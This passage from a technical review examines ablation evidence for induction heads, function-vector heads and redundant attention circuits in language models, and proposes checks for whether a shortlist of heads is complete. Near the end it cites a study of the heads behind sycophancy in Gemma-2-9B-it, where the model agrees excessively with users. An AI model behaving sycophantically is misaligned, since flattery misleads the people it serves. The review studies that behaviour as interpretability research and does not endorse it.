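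Bajaj and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a distributed circuit. They also found that removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from all layers. But choosing from half the layers means including lower-scoring heads, which alone could explain the difference. A gradual decline could come from many small contributions adding up, or from a ranking that mixes a few important heads with many that do nothing.

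The starting probabilities are also low. A model that spread its prediction evenly over the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.002, so only Mistral was clearly predicting the right word.

Removing every induction head, instead of a fixed number, can eliminate nearly all of a behaviour. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to predict synthetic token sequences from the prompt alone. With all the induction heads zeroed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so some of its ability seems to lie outside the heads that counted as induction heads. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

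### Removing the heads that feed induction

In Xu's experiments, copying also depended on heads that an induction shortlist isn't meant to find. When Xu removed the eight or nine heads in each model with the strongest previous-token pattern, accuracy on the induction task fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE.

Pythia 1B is the clearest case because its previous-token set and induction set share no heads. Removing either set stops nearly all the correct predictions, as expected of two stages in series. Each set would therefore pass the collapse test for completeness while leaving out half of the mechanism. In the other two models, the sets partly overlap, so removing the previous-token set also removes some induction heads.

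The random controls for this experiment are weaker than they look. Their reported accuracies (4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%) are identical to those of the controls for the induction heads, although the previous-token sets are at least twice as large. They appear to be the same runs, which would mean they don't match the number of heads removed here.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing the single strongest previous-token head destroyed only 1.9% of the induction gain. Removing all the strong previous-token heads at once may have a much larger effect because the remaining heads can compensate when only one is removed. The two results come from different models, tests and kinds of ablation, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

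Heads with even less obvious roles can matter too. In a follow-up, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), Xu grouped heads whose attention varied together across prompts. One group in OLMo 1B contained five first-layer heads that mostly attend to their own position, which an induction score would not select. Zeroing all five cut accuracy on the induction task from 1.00% to 0.25%, or from 20 correct sequences to five, and lowered the logit of the correct token from 2.56 to 0.99.

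This is only moderate evidence that the five heads belong to an induction circuit. The effects of ablating five random sets from the same layer varied a lot, and ablating the selected heads raised the loss by only 1.8 standard deviations more than the random average. Heads this early may also do work that all later processing depends on. Xu treats an attention pattern or a cluster as a proposed circuit that an ablation then has to confirm.

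### Earlier evidence from small models

Researchers had already seen redundancy among induction heads in a much simpler setting. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to find the matching character and copy its label, which it did with 99.99% accuracy.

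All the heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal reduced accuracy to about 98%. When every other head in the layer was switched off, Head 3 alone also reached about 98%, so either Head 3 or the other seven heads together could do nearly the whole task.

Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, though these accuracy results match the redundant toy case. Both descriptions can be right, because heads can each add to the model's margin and still look redundant when measured by accuracy. The researchers warn against relying only on experiments that remove heads, because these can wrongly dismiss a head that performs the task.

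At least in this small model, attention scores were a good guide to what a head could do, even when the model didn't need that head. Each head's performance when it was the only one left correlated closely with how much more it attended to the right label than to the wrong one. The damage from removing each head was much less informative.

The first layer had similar redundancy. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads, each of which was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A previous-token head could feed several induction heads, and an induction head could use several previous-token heads. A similar arrangement in GPT-2 small would explain why it can lose L4H11 so easily.

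The model did not need this many heads to solve the task. When the researchers trained it with only one active head in the second layer, it took longer but reached nearly the same accuracy, whichever head they chose. Extra induction heads may therefore remain because they helped the model learn faster. As in "The Hydra Effect", the redundancy arose without dropout.

Xu found another clear example in a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Some training passages contained a secret code, followed later by a request for it. The fully trained model gave the right code 84.3% of the time, and four heads in the first layer attended strongly to where the code had appeared.

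| Heads removed | Accuracy | Damage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% | −0.4 |

The effects of removing each head separately add up to 36.6 points, about half the damage from removing all four together. Someone who tested heads one at a time would find L0H15 but might well discard L0H3. Selecting heads by induction score would probably miss all four, because two-stage induction can't happen in the first layer.

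### Does the type of attention matter?

A value of K that works for one model family could be far too small for another if the number of heads needed for copying depends on architecture. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that circuits are more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention. In these models, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, whereas in ordinary multi-head attention each head has its own. Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, while Pythia models use ordinary multi-head attention.

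Venkatesh used 200 random sequences with one repeated pair and removed heads until damage to copying reached 80%. This took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B. It took only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models, even though the largest of these has about 7 billion parameters.

These numbers may not count the same thing. Venkatesh notes that removing one set of keys and values removes all the query heads that share it. If each removal in Qwen did this, the number of query heads affected could be much higher:

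| Model | Removals for 80% damage | Query heads per shared set | Query heads removed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 7 | 14 of 336 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 | 36 of 336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 7 | 42 of 784 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 1 | 22 of 384 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 1 | 28 of 1,024 |

The upper limits for the two larger Qwen models are higher than the counts for Pythia, but the true Qwen numbers could be below those limits because several removals may have affected the same shared set. On a different task, completing sentences with the right name, the top five heads in each Qwen model are neighbours in a single layer. We would expect this pattern if heads in a group shared the same ablation result.

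The effect of removing heads also looks less concentrated in Bajaj and colleagues' results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Removing 20 heads instead of one reduced the probability of the right word by about 70%, and the reduction passed 80% only when they removed 30. Their task and measure differed from Venkatesh's, so this doesn't directly contradict Venkatesh's result, but it makes six a risky choice of K for that model.

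Whether a model appears to copy also depends on the baseline. Venkatesh concluded that Pythia-160M had no measurable induction circuit because its loss on the task was 7.7 nats worse than a uniform guess. But the model predicts random tokens very badly even when they aren't repeated. Wang measured a loss of 24.6 nats on the first random block and 7.3 on its copy, compared with about 10.8 for a uniform guess. Pythia-160M therefore predicts repeated tokens much better than new ones.

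Even with comparable counts, the two families would still differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges these differences and says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

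## Using high-induction heads to explain few-shot learning

Researchers often use induction heads, which copy repeated text, to explain few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". It can't copy this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Induction heads could help only indirectly, for instance by helping the model work out that the examples pair countries with capitals.

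Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive. In an extractive task, the question contains the answer, as when the model has to pick the first of three words. Some tasks fall in between, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The right label for a new review usually appears among the examples, so a model could copy it from the most similar one. Induction heads may therefore matter much more for some few-shot tasks than for others.

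### Two measures of learning from context

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$. They liked this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt call it the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy.

Copying strongly affects this measure. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. In an ordinary model, $\Delta$ jumped during training, but the jump disappeared when they computed $\Delta$ only at positions where copying could not give the right token.

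Few-shot scores and $\Delta$ can move in opposite directions. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models with up to 3 billion parameters: a standard model, one that grew during training by duplicating its own layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Few-shot scores rose over training in all three, but $\Delta$ fell because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones.

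The subtraction also cancels any damage that is equal at both positions. If an ablation adds 0.3 nats of loss at both token 50 and token 500, $\Delta$ doesn't change. If it adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, $\Delta$ falls by 0.2. Kapl and colleagues found that removing induction heads did more harm the later a token came in the text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens. The token-loss difference will therefore make induction heads look more important than function-vector heads, even if both kinds of ablation raise the loss.

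### The case for induction heads

Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, found an early link between induction and few-shot performance in OPT-66B. They could remove up to 70% of the model's attention heads with little loss in performance on a range of tasks. Much the same heads were important across tasks, and some of them had high prefix-matching scores. The link rests only on this overlap, since they did not ablate the induction heads specifically.

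Crosbie and Shutova tested this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by replacing the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads by induction score with averages from unrelated text. They compared the damage with that from replacing random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model had to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. They left out examples that shared a word with the question, so the model had to match categories instead of words.

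The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples per prompt for the tasks with two labels and 20 for those with four.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
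| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The paper's headline figure of about 32% comes from the first row, where removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads lowers the score by 31.6 points. This is strong evidence that some heads near the top of the ranking matter for these tasks. But the effect depends heavily on K. Llama's score on the two-label word task barely changes at 1% but falls by 30 points at 3%. In InternLM2, going from 1% to 3% makes almost no difference to letter repetition but lowers the score on the four-label task by nearly 27 more points.

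They also measured how much ten examples improved performance on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. In Llama, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on judging whether a sentence was subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the top heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear gap between removing the induction heads and removing random ones.

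To test whether the heads work by induction, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy on letter repetition to 65.3%, close to the result of removing them. In InternLM2, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered accuracy further than removing those heads did (to 61.2%, compared with 72.5%), perhaps because a blocked head attends to other tokens and outputs misleading information.

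This experiment shows that the heads depend on attending to those positions, but not how they use the information there. At the final colon of a prompt, those positions hold the example labels, which followed the earlier colons. Blocking attention to the labels would disable a head that copies them, but it would also disable a head that uses them to infer the task.

Results on letter patterns also vary more than the table suggests, even setting aside *function-vector heads*. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* used the same kinds of letter task and found that removing three induction heads improved performance, although removing induction heads easily broke Llama 3.1 8B.

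Bajaj and colleagues used a few-shot task that is pure copying. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last one. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the next one in the list. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, removing 50 induction heads reduced this from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.97 to zero with induction heads removed and was 1.00 with random heads removed. But removing 100 random heads also reduced Qwen's score to zero, so a comparison at 100 heads can't show an effect specific to induction heads.

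The same Llama model hardly copied from word lists when it was given no examples. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the examples seem to make the model start copying. Induction heads then help carry out the copying, but this doesn't mean they also identify copying as the task from the examples.

### Function-vector heads

Another kind of head might recognise the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) found that a few heads write a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. These are called function-vector (FV) heads. Adding the antonym vector to the model's activations can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

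Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads with induction heads in 12 models, namely seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored every head on each task $t$ as follows:

1. They gave the model prompts with ten correct examples and averaged the head's output over them. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^t$.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and recorded the probability of the right answer $y$ to the final question.
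3. They ran the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ again with the head's output replaced by $\bar{a}_h^t$, and recorded how much that probability rose.

The FV score is the average rise over prompts and tasks:

$$\text{FV}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde{p}}\left[P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, h := \bar{a}_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})\right]$$

Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt reads "hot: short, tall: dark, light: cold, big:" and the model gives "small" a probability of 2%. If inserting one head's average output raises this to 5%, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. Inserting the output is a kind of denoising, so this score, unlike the induction score, measures an effect on the model's answer.

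In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that FV heads and induction heads are mostly distinct.

The lists are too short for a lack of overlap to mean much. Each list contains one head in the smallest model and about eight in a model with 384 heads. Two unrelated lists of eight would share only 0.17 heads on average, so they would usually have no overlap by chance. The percentiles are more informative. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV score.

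### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores can also remove FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated the top heads on each list without excluding those that appeared on both. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute FV scores. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more and the effects of removing them became more similar.

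They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion, removing the $n$ heads with the highest induction scores among those outside the top 2% by FV score. They ablated FV heads in the same way, excluding the top 2% by induction score.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the FV heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the induction heads still did substantial damage. This gap grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

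The token-loss difference, by contrast, fell more when induction heads were removed than when FV heads were removed in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, whose evidence came from the token-loss difference.

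Kapl and colleagues repeated the exclusion experiment in their 3-billion-parameter models and again found that FV heads mattered more for few-shot scores and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. But when they removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt few-shot scores more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. A model's reliance on its induction heads therefore depends partly on whether it is standard, grown or looped, even with the same training data and a similar depth.

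Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a simpler mechanism from which FV heads develop. They also consider that an FV head might combine induction with something else, so that its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied.

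### How much the exclusion test can show

Exclusion is also a top-K cut, made on FV score instead of induction score. Typical FV heads fall in the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which corresponds to ranks of roughly 51 to 102 in a model with 1,024 heads. A shortlist of the top 10% by induction would include many of them, and exclusion removes them from the shortlist before the ablation. The experiment shows that the remaining induction heads matter little while these shared heads still work. It doesn't show whether the shared heads help because they find and copy labels, write a summary of the task, or do both.

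The reverse experiment has a similar weakness. It spares only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so an FV head at the 90th percentile still counts as a non-induction FV head. Yin and Steinhardt use the damage from removing this group as evidence against the idea that FV heads combine two mechanisms. That argument depends on the removed heads having low induction scores, which being outside the top 2% doesn't guarantee. Their scores may well be low, since most heads in these models score low and even the 90th percentile could be a small value. Reporting the damage from removing FV heads below a fixed induction score would strengthen the case.

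The comparison also favors the heads with high FV scores, because they were chosen for making the right answer more likely on few-shot tasks, while the high-induction heads were chosen for attending to the right position in random text. We should therefore expect the high-FV heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. The result isn't circular, because the heads were tested on tasks other than those used to select them, but a fairer comparison would use heads chosen for their measured effect on copying.

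Another possibility is that induction heads can supply some of the same information as FV heads, so removing the induction heads does no damage while the FV heads are present. The exclusion experiments always keep the top heads on one list when they ablate the other. Removing both groups and comparing the damage with that from removing the FV heads alone would show whether the induction heads contribute anything when the FV heads are gone.

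Removing a group of heads can also have a small effect because larger effects within the group cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples, such as labelling a pair of numbers A if their sum is above 7. Some task-sensitive heads supported the right label and others opposed it. In Pythia 410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed them.

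The two groups' effects cancelled almost perfectly under zero ablation, but under mean ablation, which Yin and Steinhardt used, removing both groups lowered the log-odds by 0.17. The intact model was also right only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. The result shows why a group's total effect is weak evidence about its members, but not how many opposing heads a standard FV list contains, because Wang chose candidates by their direct contribution to the answer instead of the standard FV score. The heads' roles also depended on the task, since one group that opposed the right answer on the number task supported it on antonyms.

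Finally, the two sides used different tasks. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of the 45 tasks they draw on as abstractive. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word tasks, the answer is always one of a few arbitrary labels that appear throughout the prompt, which suits copying much better. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the earlier ablations hurt performance because some of the removed heads were also FV heads. An exclusion experiment on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks in Llama-3-8B would test this directly. Crosbie and Shutova say that their ablations can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

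### Other heads that few-shot tasks may need

Neither list is meant to include every head that helps a model use its examples. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. These heads matter for tasks such as word translation, while ordinary induction heads matter for text that can only be copied token by token. When the researchers removed ordinary induction heads, models tended to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have copied exactly. A list of heads chosen by induction score can therefore leave out heads that are needed for translation.

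Other heads help when a token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. After a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, an induction head at a later "San" could attend to either "Antonio" or "Francisco". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studied this with short blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. The right prediction after "c" depends on which block that "c" is in.

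Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of block, while those in earlier layers usually did not. To find out what guided the later heads, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current block was of the same type as the previous one. They called the heads with this information context-matching heads. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, removing all heads for which the classifier was more than 85% accurate sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads reduced it much less.

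Some of these context-matching heads attend to the previous token, so removing the whole set may simply break ordinary induction. A test in Qwen2.5-1.5B rules this out for one pair of heads. When the researchers removed L13H4, the induction head L14H3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost entirely lost its ability to choose the ones from the right block.

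The induction score is unlikely to reveal this kind of dependence. In the usual test, each random token has occurred only once before, so a head has only one successor to attend to. L14H3 could score about as well without L13H4, even though the model needs both heads when the context is ambiguous.

The task itself can also be spread over several heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how models learn from examples to give sums that are one too high, as in "1+1=3". Several heads write to the position of the equals sign, and each supplies a different part of the instruction to add one, so an explanation that includes only one or two of them would cover only part of what the model has learned.

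### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows which heads a finished model uses, but not whether it needed induction to learn few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested this with their model that got no training signal from tokens it could predict by copying. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random text was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The drop wasn't simply due to learning from fewer tokens. They also trained a model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, it copied correctly 93.5% of the time, about the same as the ordinary model, compared with 13.3% for the model that ignored copyable tokens.

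They then gave both models five examples of each of 34 abstractive tasks. They repeated the test with prompts in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the billion-parameter models.

| Task | Ordinary | Copying suppressed | Ordinary, answer not in examples | Suppressed, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
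| Topic of news stories | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The model trained without a reward for copying was much worse at classifying reviews and news stories, where the right label normally appears in the examples. It was also worse at most extractive tasks. Its accuracy at picking the first of five words was 17.1%, against 95.6% for the ordinary model. But it was better at giving capitals and plurals, which a model mostly has to produce from its own knowledge. This helps reconcile the ablation results, since film reviews were also the task on which removing induction heads hurt Llama most.

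The last two columns exaggerate the advantage of suppressing copying. When every example has a different answer from the question, a model that copies a label is always wrong. The training method also teaches the model to avoid repeating itself, which helps on these prompts, rather than only removing the reward for copying. This happens because training ignores the positions where an earlier continuation recurs, so predicting that continuation is always a mistake at the remaining positions. The average scores in the first two columns are a better guide, and they show that a model can learn abstractive tasks about equally well with much weaker copying.

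Şahin and colleagues also found that FV heads still formed in this model and mattered more for abstractive tasks than heads with high prefix-matching scores. This is evidence against the idea that FV heads must first develop as strong induction heads, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction, because the model kept some ability to copy. In the ordinary model, removing only the two strongest previous-token heads, which an induction shortlist leaves out, brought accuracy close to zero. The model with suppressed copying was less sensitive to their loss.

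Two earlier attempts to prevent copying failed. In one, the researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters and reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. New high-scoring heads kept forming, and the model ended up with three times as many as it would have had without the resets.

They also tried penalising the induction score itself during training. The scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random text. Its heads attended one position later than induction heads do. In the text "A B C … A", an induction head attends from the second A to B, but these heads attended to C, whose residual stream can carry the information that B came before it. The model could copy B from there, and attention to C would not raise the induction score.

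## Testing whether a shortlist is complete

Nobody has a list of a new model's true copying heads, so a researcher can only test a shortlist indirectly. Each of the five checks below tests for a different sign of missing heads, and a shortlist can pass some and fail others.

All five depend on code that actually removes the chosen heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result also has 768 entries, but each one mixes all 12 heads, so the first 64 are not the first head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that treats them as if they were. On a short copying task, the effects this code measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.06 with the effects of removing each head before the mixing. The two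 lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

The measure of performance also needs to be able to show a decline. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison. Its accuracy on the arithmetic problems therefore couldn't fall, and its accuracy on the copying examples could stay near 100% even if the model became much less confident. The log-probability of the right token avoids both problems.

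### Check 1: remove the shortlist and compare it with random sets

The first check is to remove all the shortlisted heads together and compare the result with matched random controls, because removing heads one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads in Qwen-VL 7B that favour the model's prior knowledge over what an image shows. Removing 21 of these heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head would not have changed the answer.

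One random set isn't enough either. When Xu removed the 11 heads in Pythia 1B with an induction selectivity of at least 10, accuracy fell to zero. Xu then removed random heads from the same layers, first with one seed and later with eight more:

| Model | Intact | First random set | Average of eight more | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% | 28.30% |
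| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% | 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% | 15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, one random set of heads raised accuracy almost ninefold, and another cut it by more than four fifths. Xu tried removing the most suspicious heads from the first set separately but couldn't explain the increase.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when the first has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate otherwise. But if the first set in Pythia 1B had left accuracy near 4%, Xu would have stopped there under this rule and missed the wide spread. Drawing several sets every time is safer.

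The number of sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the shortlist, Huang's estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With five random sets, $p$ can't be lower than 1/6, even if the shortlist does more damage than any of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

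Huang used 1,000 random sets, but saved computation by averaging the effects of removing each head alone. This shortcut doesn't suit a test for distributed circuits because it can't detect redundant heads. The random sets need joint ablation too.

A shortlist that passes this check contains heads that matter more than a typical set from the same layers, but they may not be copying heads. Huang's five most damaging heads in GPT-2 small beat the random sets on the copying task ($p = 0.001$), but three were in the first layer, where two-stage induction is impossible, and none was among the five with the highest induction scores. Huang also found only weak evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic ($p = 0.078$), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat ($p = 0.274$), so some of the damage may not be specific to copying.

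Passing also doesn't rule out an equally important group of heads elsewhere. Xu trained the small secret-code model from six different seeds. In one version, Xu's method selected four heads in the last two layers. Removing them cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%. But removing four first-layer heads that Xu had found in a different version, and that weren't on this version's list, cut it to 25.1%. The random heads came only from the last two layers, so general disruption to the first layer could explain some of this damage.

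### Check 2: keep only the shortlist

The second check is to run the faithfulness test with the MLPs left in place. If the model still copies about as well as before, the shortlisted heads are sufficient. Other heads may also be able to do the same job, as in Singh and colleagues' small model.

Bektursun's *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ran the test on six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, which contain 192 heads. Bektursun kept these layers frozen and trained a small interface that let them process strings of bits. The shortlist had four heads. They scored well on attending to matching words in English text, and each was one of the two heads whose removal hurt performance most on at least one of four bit tasks. One task, associative recall, is close to induction, because the model sees a list of items, then one of them again, and has to produce the item that followed it.

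The table gives the share of bits the model got wrong, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Heads kept | Associative recall | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| All except the four | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Only the four | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Four random heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The four heads are not sufficient for associative recall, nor are they necessary, since the other 188 do almost as well without them. The other tasks require the four heads and many others. In an earlier trained version, removing one of the four raised the error on associative recall by about 0.10, more than removing any other single head. Bektursun suggests that each newly trained interface can use different heads.

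Failing this check is weak evidence about the heads on the list, because four useful heads will perform at chance, just as four useless ones would, if the test has removed something they depend on. An induction shortlist will almost always fail, because it leaves out the previous-token heads. A more informative test also keeps the strongest previous-token heads, then adds heads from further down the induction ranking until the copying returns. The number of heads added roughly indicates how much the shortlist was missing.

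### Check 3: vary K and plot the damage

The third check removes the top head, then the top two, and so on down the ranking, and plots the damage against the number of heads removed, K. The plot should also include a curve for heads removed in random order, because removing enough heads of any kind will break a model. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) is a useful template, although it studies an image model. It compares the ranked curve with the average of 20 random orderings, shaded to show one standard deviation. However, it ranks and tests the heads on the same 16 images, which favours the ranked curve. Huang avoided this by choosing heads on half of the examples and measuring their effect on the other half.

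A plateau after heavy damage suggests that heads further down this ranking add little. It may also mean that the measure can't fall any further, as was nearly the case in OLMo 1B after Xu removed two heads.

A plateau near zero damage is harder to interpret. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads in a model of gene activity in cells by how well their attention matched known links between genes, then measured how well the model predicted the effects of disturbing a gene. The intact model scored 0.704. With the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads removed, it scored 0.704, 0.704, 0.703 and 0.701. Making the top heads attend evenly to everything, or disabling some of the MLPs, also barely changed the score.

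The study interprets this as distributed redundancy. The curve would look the same if these heads had nothing to do with the prediction. The study also suggests the relevant computation may lie outside the attention patterns. Before drawing either conclusion, a researcher needs an intervention that does lower the score, to show that the score can detect damage.

A steady decline could come from many small contributions or from a few important heads scattered through the ranking. Removing each successive block of heads separately from the intact model can help tell these apart. Removing any block should do some damage if many small contributions add up, but removing most blocks should do none if only a few heads matter.

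A late jump suggests that the last backup head has been removed, or that an essential head was ranked low. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found such a jump while studying three kinds of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Gemma-2-9B-it. They measured how much removing heads changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

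| Kind of agreement | Top six removed | Sum of single effects | Top ten removed | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From warmth | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| To win approval | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| To avoid conflict | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.048 |

Removing the top six heads together did less than a quarter of the damage expected from adding up their individual effects. Removing ten heads did 12 to 22 times as much damage as removing six, which roughly matched or exceeded the sum of their individual effects. Someone who stopped at six would conclude that these heads hardly matter. Jain and colleagues don't say whether the ten include the original six, so the increase could also come from removing different heads.

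Disabling even the top ten heads produced only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of disabling a full layer, which Jain and colleagues take as evidence that the computation is distributed. This comparison underrates the shortlist because disabling a whole layer also disrupts grammar, word choice and everything else the layer does. Ten heads could therefore account for most of a specific behaviour and still produce a small share of that effect. The change in sycophancy would be a better denominator.

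### Check 4: remove the shortlist and search again

The fourth check looks for backup heads. The researcher removes the shortlisted heads and scores every other head again without them. The ablation can only change what later layers receive, so any head whose induction score rises must be in a later layer than at least one removed head. A head whose score rises sharply is a good candidate for a backup, but testing it requires removing it along with the shortlist.

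If no score rises, no other head has started to attend in the way that the induction score measures. But this check misses whatever the induction score misses. L30H7 had one of the most specific effects on sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found, yet none of their six measures of attention and output size singled it out. L26H12 had the largest shift in attention but almost no effect when removed. It is therefore better to search again by ablating more heads and measuring the damage, at least among the heads that an induction score might miss.

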